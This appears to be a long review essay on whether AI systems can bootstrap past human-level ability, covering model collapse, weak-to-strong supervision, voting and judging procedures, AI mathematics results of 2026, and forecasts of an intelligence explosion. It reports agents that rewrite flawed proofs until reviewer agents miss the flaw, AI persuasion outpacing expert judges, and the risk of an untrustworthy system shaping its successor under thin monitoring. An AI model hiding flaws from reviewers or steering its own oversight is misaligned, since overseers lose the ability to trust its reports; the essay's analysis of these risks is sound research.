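In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) retrained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. The models lost the rarer parts of the original text first and later began to write nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church-building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth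 of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally delete their old data when they add new text. In a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy points, the error after *n* rounds of replacing the data is *n* times the error of the first round. If each round's data is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first round. In their experiments with language models and image generators, the models also stayed about as good as the first one when the data accumulated.

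The reply shows how to prevent a decline, but its method requires a collection of text that grows every round. There is no reason to expect a model trained on both the original text and its own unfiltered output to become better than the original text made it. Improvement requires a way to choose which new text to keep.

### Weak judges and strong students

A judge can sometimes be useful despite being much weaker than the system it trains. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, in work that first appeared in December 2023. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise systems cleverer than themselves. A small model played the part of the people, and labelled examples for a larger one to learn from. They measured the result by

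(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

If a teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, a student trained on the teacher's answers 75 per cent, and a student trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the first student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the second student.

The students nearly always beat the teachers they were trained to imitate. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, they recovered about a quarter of the gap. That rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, including where it disagreed with the teacher. On the task closest to real supervision, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

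Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping with chess puzzles. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. But each student already had more ability than its teacher from its original training, and the labels only drew that ability out. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's idea of small steps in supervision but leaves open where the stronger student comes from.

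OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Other researchers continued the theoretical work. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar and colleagues proved that for a certain class of prediction problems, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This requires the student to already have a good internal description of the task, so that its disagreements with the teacher tend to be corrections. A model of the same size that has learned only from the teacher lacks this advantage.

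### A million steps without retraining

Amplification can also help without any training afterwards. Meyerson and colleagues showed this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that averages even one mistake every 500 moves has practically no chance of completing it.

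The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy saw only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which it took as a sign of confusion, and kept asking new copies until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree, a required lead of *k* votes gives the right move with probability

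*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If a model is right 99.8 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a small increase in the required lead makes a very large difference.

| Required lead | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 500 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 250,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

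The researchers used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. This is strong evidence that a group of unreliable copies can be far more reliable than any single copy.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no copy had to work out what to do, and a short computer program could have followed it just as well. Each position fits in a few lines, whereas some participants in Ought's relay spent their whole shift reading notes. Every move has exactly one right answer, so votes are easy to count. A vote couldn't combine two good drafts of a textbook paragraph, because they could have hardly a word in common. The result therefore shows superhuman endurance but no improvement in the quality of the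 ideas.

### Verifiers on harder questions

The bootstrapping argument requires each round to start where the last one stopped, so the questions must get harder. Harder questions require a more accurate verifier. If a verifier passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, a larger share of the answers it passes will be wrong when the model succeeds less often.

| Model's success rate | Share of accepted answers that are right |
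|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If only one answer in 1,000 is right, the verifier can pass no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000 if 90 per cent of the accepted answers are to be right. A proof checker can meet that standard, and so can a thorough set of tests for a program. Where such checks exist, the experiments support most of the bootstrapping argument. Amplification finds better answers, and training lets the model achieve much of that gain in a single try. It is still unclear how many rounds the model can go through before its answers lose their variety.

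Elsewhere, the argument depends on building a verifier that improves as fast as the model does. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability", because current reward training relies on tasks with objective answers and automatic checks. A business plan or a theory of history would have to be judged by a person or another model, and these experiments provide no evidence that either would accept only one bad answer in 9,000.

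Even an exact check may cover too little, since an answer key does not verify the reasoning that led to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning, by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changed. It also tested whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding right answers did not guarantee either property. Anyone hoping to supervise a bootstrapped system by reading its reasoning would therefore need to measure both properties reliably and reward them too.

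## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Most of the retraining experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, on questions whose answers were already known. Developers trained the largest commercial models in the same way, first to imitate human text and then by reward. In 2026 some of these models produced proofs that mathematicians had tried and failed to find, so they have surpassed human experts at some tasks. It is harder to establish how they did so. The most direct evidence on amplification comes from researchers measuring a strong model with and without a procedure around it.

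### Agents organised like a research group

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system built from many calls to Gemini models that were given no special training. One agent coordinates the project and hands pieces of it to others, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. An agent can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass, and a report is complete only when every reviewer agent has approved it.

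Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, tested the system on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath problems. One of the mathematicians who wrote the problems explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that a professional might work on such a problem or give it to an advanced postdoc. Epoch's own staff entered the problems, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19 per cent, or about nine problems, in Epoch's usual test.

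The two tests differed in more than teamwork. Epoch's usual test limits how much text a model can produce, while the group of agents had 48 hours and no such limit. The agents could also search the literature and pass proofs to Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. Access to Deep Think can't fully explain the difference in results, because the group also beat a single call to Deep Think on Google's own set of 100 problems.

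Three of those 100 problems show where the gains came from. In one, about tilings, the single models tried to solve the problem by theory alone, while the group turned it into a form that a standard logic program could solve. In another, the group found the exact statement of a theorem in a published paper. In the third, reviewer agents caught errors similar to those the single models had made. Only in the third did copies improve on each other's thinking. The second relied on outside knowledge, which would not be available for a question that no paper addresses.

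The reviewers also caused a problem. When an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewers could no longer detect the flaw. Zheng and colleagues say this is rare. It is still the obfuscated arguments problem, but without a dishonest debater, and a developer who trained the next model on approved reports would also be training it on reports with undetected flaws.

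The system's published successes in research also involved people. The mathematician M. Lackenby gave it an open question about finite groups. A reviewer agent rejected the system's proof, but Lackenby saw a clever strategy in it and knew how to fill the gap. He thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area.

The advantage from this procedure disappeared within four months, when a better model overtook the whole group of agents. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that this model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4.

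### Choosing among 29 attempts

Johan Land, an independent researcher, tried a simpler procedure on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a program that collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. GPT-5.2 supplies 21, Gemini 3 supplies seven and Claude Opus 4.5 supplies one. In some attempts the model works from text, in some it works from pictures and in some it writes a program. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each reads all of them side by side, including their reasoning, and picks the two answers it considers most likely to be correct.

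Land's system solved 72.9 per cent of a set of puzzles that Land had never seen, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone solved 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. More computation doesn't by itself account for the difference, because GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle and solved only 54.2 per cent. Land's system also combined models from three companies, and each could solve some puzzles that the others couldn't. A thousand copies of one imitator would have less of this variety.

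Land's records from the public puzzles, on which he had tuned the program, make it possible to separate the attempts from the judging.

| How the program picks its two guesses | Test grids solved, out of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 |
| The judges choose among the attempts | 127 |
| The judges may also build a new answer | 128 |
| A perfect judge chooses among the attempts | 144 |

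Judging gained seven grids, and in all of them the most common answers were wrong. In one, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges included the only right attempt among their guesses. Voting and low-temperature sampling discard rare good ideas like this one. The judges also passed over a right answer 17 times, often because they sided with the majority.

There was no reliable verifier, because a program can check a rule against a puzzle's examples, but many wrong rules fit the examples perfectly. The result is modest evidence that a model can judge better than it can answer, even without such a verifier. More strikingly, the judges solved one grid by building a new answer when all 29 attempts at it were wrong. But ARC-AGI-2 contains only puzzles that at least two people have solved, so none of this is superhuman. Land also expected the gap between his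 program and a single model to narrow as models improved.

### One model, two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, uses small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two sets of scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

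| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised Astra's score by removing a handicap, which is different from amplification. With the standard harness, the model has to pick up a problem from notes, as Ought's relay workers did. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter, so the higher score didn't come from more thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement that people credit to a clever procedure may likewise come from letting a model use abilities it already had.

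With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. They came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra beat typical players, but nobody has compared it with the best. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. The results show that a model can learn an unfamiliar system quickly within its context, which Steven Byrnes had accepted was possible over short periods, but the games don't test the years of learning he considers impossible for a model with fixed weights.

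### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of AI going beyond what people knew. It also has an unusually good verifier, since a proof written in Lean either passes the checker or fails. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result is important (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Some claims made without such checks have been wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, but it had only found solutions already in the literature. The results of 2026 are much stronger. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three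 dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, had criticized using them to measure AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) observe that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But they call the solutions to three of them, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. They also relay the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. Outsiders therefore rarely know how many problems a model attempted, what the attempts cost, how much people helped or how much of the solution was already in print.

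The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. It must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3 per cent), and the four other models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

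According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI published on 6 October. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. OpenAI also said that most came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

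If each family counts as one problem, the model produced something publishable on about 9 per cent of them. This figure is rough because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish. The single prompt is more informative because, if OpenAI's account is right, the model did most of this work without a group of agents around it, so the ability came from the model itself and its long reasoning.

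### How the proofs have held up

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, after a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is concerned about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but says that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

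Even a Lean proof can leave doubt about what has been proved. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always behave well and carries a million-dollar prize. The model worked on it for 88 hours, and formalising and checking took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the computer has not checked the one that people can read.

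OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, each dependent on a different kind of check. One proves a conjecture about how waves concentrate, in all dimensions from two up. The model produced the final proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). Another is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, under which certain logic puzzles cannot be solved fundamentally faster than by exhaustive search. Inc. Russia reports that the text and a Lean version are public, and that two of the three experts coordinating the review helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. The third concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists assess whether it is correct.

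The verified results are answers that no person had, but it is less clear whether they contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. In the terms of the transcendence experiments, many of the proofs could be skill generalisation on a huge scale, by a system trained on every branch of mathematics. That would still be superhuman, but through breadth of knowledge and persistent searching more than through deeper thought. Experts will need time to tell the two apart, and they are slowed down by poor writing in the manuscripts, some of which one mathematician described as AI slop.

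### Winning an argument

Persuasion has no equivalent of a proof checker, but researchers can measure afterwards whether somebody changed their mind or gave money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

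Most of the AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A good imitator running on fast hardware might be expected to show this kind of superhuman performance, which comes from speed and volume. The experiments compared finished systems, so they can't show whether reward training contributed.

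The result matters more for trust, because debate and amplification both rely on people to pick the better answer. If a system persuades better than any expert, convincing a judge is weaker evidence that it is right.

### Research without a ready check

AI systems have also beaten people at improving computer programs when another program can score the result. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to propose changes to an algorithm, tests each version automatically and builds on the highest-scoring versions. The method needs both the automatic test and the search, and people choose the problem and write the test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar projects in AI research, including one in which agents exceeded the human baseline for training a small language model quickly.

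Kirgis and colleagues tested how an AI agent does research when it has no score to improve. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computation and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

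Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty machines. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents responded poorly when these ideas failed. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after weak tests, and then argued that no solution was possible, although it had 110 hours left.

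Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts. Over fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible generation-verification gap here, which developers could use for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Nobody can tell whether the reviewers' verdicts would be useful as a reward until someone tests the reviewers on good papers too.

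The researchers also tried self-improvement on a small scale. After some early runs, they asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to redesign the procedure around the agents. It made broad changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But they finished before GPT-6 Astra appeared, and AI improves so quickly that failures seen in July may be gone by winter.

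Other evidence suggests that the lack of an automatic check isn't the only obstacle. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees graded proofs that four AI systems had written in ordinary mathematical prose. For seven of the ten research problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. Those problems came with a precise statement of what to prove, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to start again.

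A board game test points to a related weakness. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at Epoch who let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro keep notes on what they had learned from each game. The models were no better after 30 games. Each game gave them a clear result, but they lacked a way to learn from it, as Byrnes would predict for models whose weights stay fixed.

### Why outsiders can't divide the credit

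A model could have become able to prove new theorems in several ways, and a finished proof would look the same in each case. The model may be a larger imitator that has absorbed enough mathematics to combine results nobody had put together. Training with rewards from a proof checker may have taught it to reason in ways that are rare in its training text. Or its developers may have trained it on the best work that earlier models produced with the help of added procedures, which would be bootstrapping in the full sense.

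In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI credits a combination of advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems and the average computation, but it has not named the model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has not published the prompts either.

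An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations, but only the company that owns both models can run it. The company would give the base model the same 4,000 problems, let it try each one hundreds or thousands of times, and check its proofs with Lean. If the base model solved most of what the trained model solved, training with rewards mainly made existing ability reliable, as Yue and colleagues argued for smaller models. If it solved almost none, training added an ability that repeated sampling from the base model couldn't reach in practice.

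The extent of human help is also hard to establish. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied the allegation. Without access to the training data and the full record of the model's work, outsiders can't determine how much of the solution came from the model.

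## Forecasts of how hard and how fast the step would be

Forecasts of the interval between human-level and clearly superhuman AI range from about a year to more than thirty. Some of this spread arises because forecasters define the start and end of the interval differently. They also disagree about whether the method that reaches human level can go past it, and about how much faster AI research would go once AI systems did the work.

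### Methods that can go past human level

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if human-level AI comes from an extendible method, AI smarter than any human will follow soon after, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" is not unreasonable.

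Some methods fail this test. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain neuron by neuron, may fail too, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought emulations could still help by running faster, working in large clusters or showing researchers how thinking works, but some other method would then have to take over. He expected machine learning to be extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

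Developers build an imitator of human text by machine learning, but they train it to match people, which is why Cotton-Barratt expected progress to slow near human level. AlphaGo Zero showed that training by reward is extendible in Go. For a system trained by both imitation and reward, the strength of Chalmers's argument depends on how much of the system's ability developers can keep improving.

Getting from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence requires the further assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He grants that it might fail because of diminishing returns, with each generation gaining only half as much as the one before.

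He also pointed out that an explosion needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming. Whether anything else improves along with it is a separate question, and he thought the answer might be different for science than for wisdom or happiness.

### AI systems as AI researchers

Most arguments for a short interval assume that AI systems will work on AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky that depends on speed alone. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and AI systems running on the faster computers do that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits rule out the infinite speed this implies. The calculation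 also includes only the time designers spend thinking, but manufacturing each new chip takes time too.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI forecasting, puts more weight on the number of workers. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips, which can then run a great many copies of it. A company whose model could do a researcher's job would gain a large research staff almost at once, and could assign it to improving the model. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes AI companies as already trying to build such a "digital worker", able to complete open-ended tasks.

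In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work. He thought a slow transition to superintelligence was unlikely, partly because the effort going into improving the system could jump at that point.

These arguments are stronger than the bootstrapping argument in one way. The AI researchers can use any method that works, including new learning algorithms and training by reward, so the arguments don't depend on a team of imitators outthinking its members by discussion. They do assume that extra researchers produce proportionate extra progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research. If each experiment depends on the result of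 the last, even a million researchers have to run the experiments one at a time.

### What surveys ask about the interval

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a system existing, and within thirty. The median answers from 170 respondents were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 per cent.

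AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked a similar question of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents, and the median estimate was a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. "Vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a system that thought no better than an ordinary person but cost a thousandth as much would count.

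A bigger problem is that the forecasts start after machines have already surpassed people at every task. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers therefore concern the later step from better to vastly better, and leave out the earlier step from imitating human reasoning to reasoning better.

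Answers to questions like these also depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two milestones are close to equivalent, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. A median of thirty years for the interval is therefore weak evidence that any particular step would take thirty years.

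The surveys are better evidence of researchers' opinions than of how fast the step would be, because nobody can check how well researchers forecast a transition that has never happened. Before the recent systems existed, most of the researchers who responded thought vastly superhuman AI was likely within a few decades of human-level AI, and the typical respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought a leap within two years was unlikely.

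### Estimates built from models

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, forecast the speed of the step with a model of computing, software and research effort. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the model estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent chance of falling between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Better software in effect provides more computing power, which allows more software research. Davidson noted that this loop could either speed up or die down, and the range covers both possibilities.

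The best-known estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, superintelligence arrives roughly a year after AI takes over coding. The group had asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with plenty of AI help but the same amount of computing, and most had said somewhat faster. In the forecast, these gains compound because each improved system speeds up work on the next. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the group's Eli Lifland explains that they thought there were no good scenarios that played events all the way through. Such a scenario has to commit to one path, so its dates look more definite than the reasoning behind them.

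AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast with a single model of the whole period. In the model, AI first takes over coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. After that, the pace depends on whether improvements in taste outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they do, each advance comes sooner than the last; otherwise progress slows, even though no human is holding it up.

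Research taste is also the skill that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked. The interval in these forecasts starts when coding, which has good automatic checks, is automated. Most of it is the time needed to get from there to good judgment about research, which has few such checks. Forecasters should therefore expect a longer interval if they think the experiments in this area show a lasting weakness than if they think the next model will fix it.

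The group's own revisions suggest that such estimates are not firm. The 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift in the starting date that is longer than the whole interval in *AI 2027*.

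The table compares the points at which each forecast starts and stops the clock.

| Forecast | Clock starts when AI | Clock stops when AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Matches an average human | Surpasses the most intelligent human | Within decades |
| Müller and Bostrom | Matches a typical person in most professions | Greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 75% within 30 years |
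| AI Impacts, 2022 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | Is vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| Davidson | Could do 20% of cognitive tasks | Could do all of them | 2.9 years (median) |
| *AI 2027* | Takes over coding | Is superintelligent | About a year |

Davidson's forecast measures time from the starting point furthest below human level, yet his median is far shorter than the survey estimates. The disagreement between the forecasts is therefore larger than the difference between their numbers.

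Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) decline to give an interval in *From AGI to ASI*. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through more spending, better chips and more efficient algorithms. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. AI would then improve by ten equal steps if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, or ten-billion-fold if ability grows in proportion to effective compute. They think the truth could lie anywhere between, and that progress could equally run into the limits of current methods by 2030.

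They are more confident about cost. Even if the best systems stopped improving, they expect the computing cost of a given job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A superhuman number of copies is therefore much easier to forecast than superhuman quality of thought.

### How much research AI companies have handed over

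*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that AI companies publish about their use of AI in research. Anthropic rates its research and development on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By its own rating, the share of work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of AI effort for every day of human work.

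None of these figures measures speed. Suppose research consisted of tasks done one after another, and AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly. The research would take 74 per cent as long as before, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. As AI takes over more of the work, the remaining human share has more effect on the speed. Anthropic says Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A session that never had to wait would finish five times as fast, so the company has a strong reason to let Claude work without asking for that input.

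Pistillo and colleagues argue that this pressure will lead companies to hand over decisions as well as labour. People still choose the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model, but in one recent Anthropic project AI agents designed every experiment and the human only set the direction. An untrustworthy system could shape the training and testing of its successor, so a handover could make the step both quick and unsafe. By Anthropic's figures, people look at only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its automatic monitors flag each week.

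Pistillo and colleagues cite a conclusion by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI systems used inside Anthropic are probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are the ones with good verifiers, so progress on other tasks could be much slower. Anthropic has also said that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it hadn't yet done so.

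### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

When AI speeds up research, the boost may eventually level off, or each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates these two cases. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

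Their test multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI ability) × (AI ability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more research effort yields about 1 per cent more efficiency, which makes the first quantity about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 of a point, which makes the third quantity 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if an extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

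To see whether AI is near that threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said a recent model made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), well short of the 15 per cent threshold.

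With these figures, an extra point on the index eventually adds another 0.56 of a point, which adds 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. In the model, a loop of that strength could more than double the long-run pace of progress and still depend on people supplying more staff and chips. The doubling that METR found therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself.

The result is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They list other estimates of algorithmic progress, the highest being tenfold a year. Using that figure in their test, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent.

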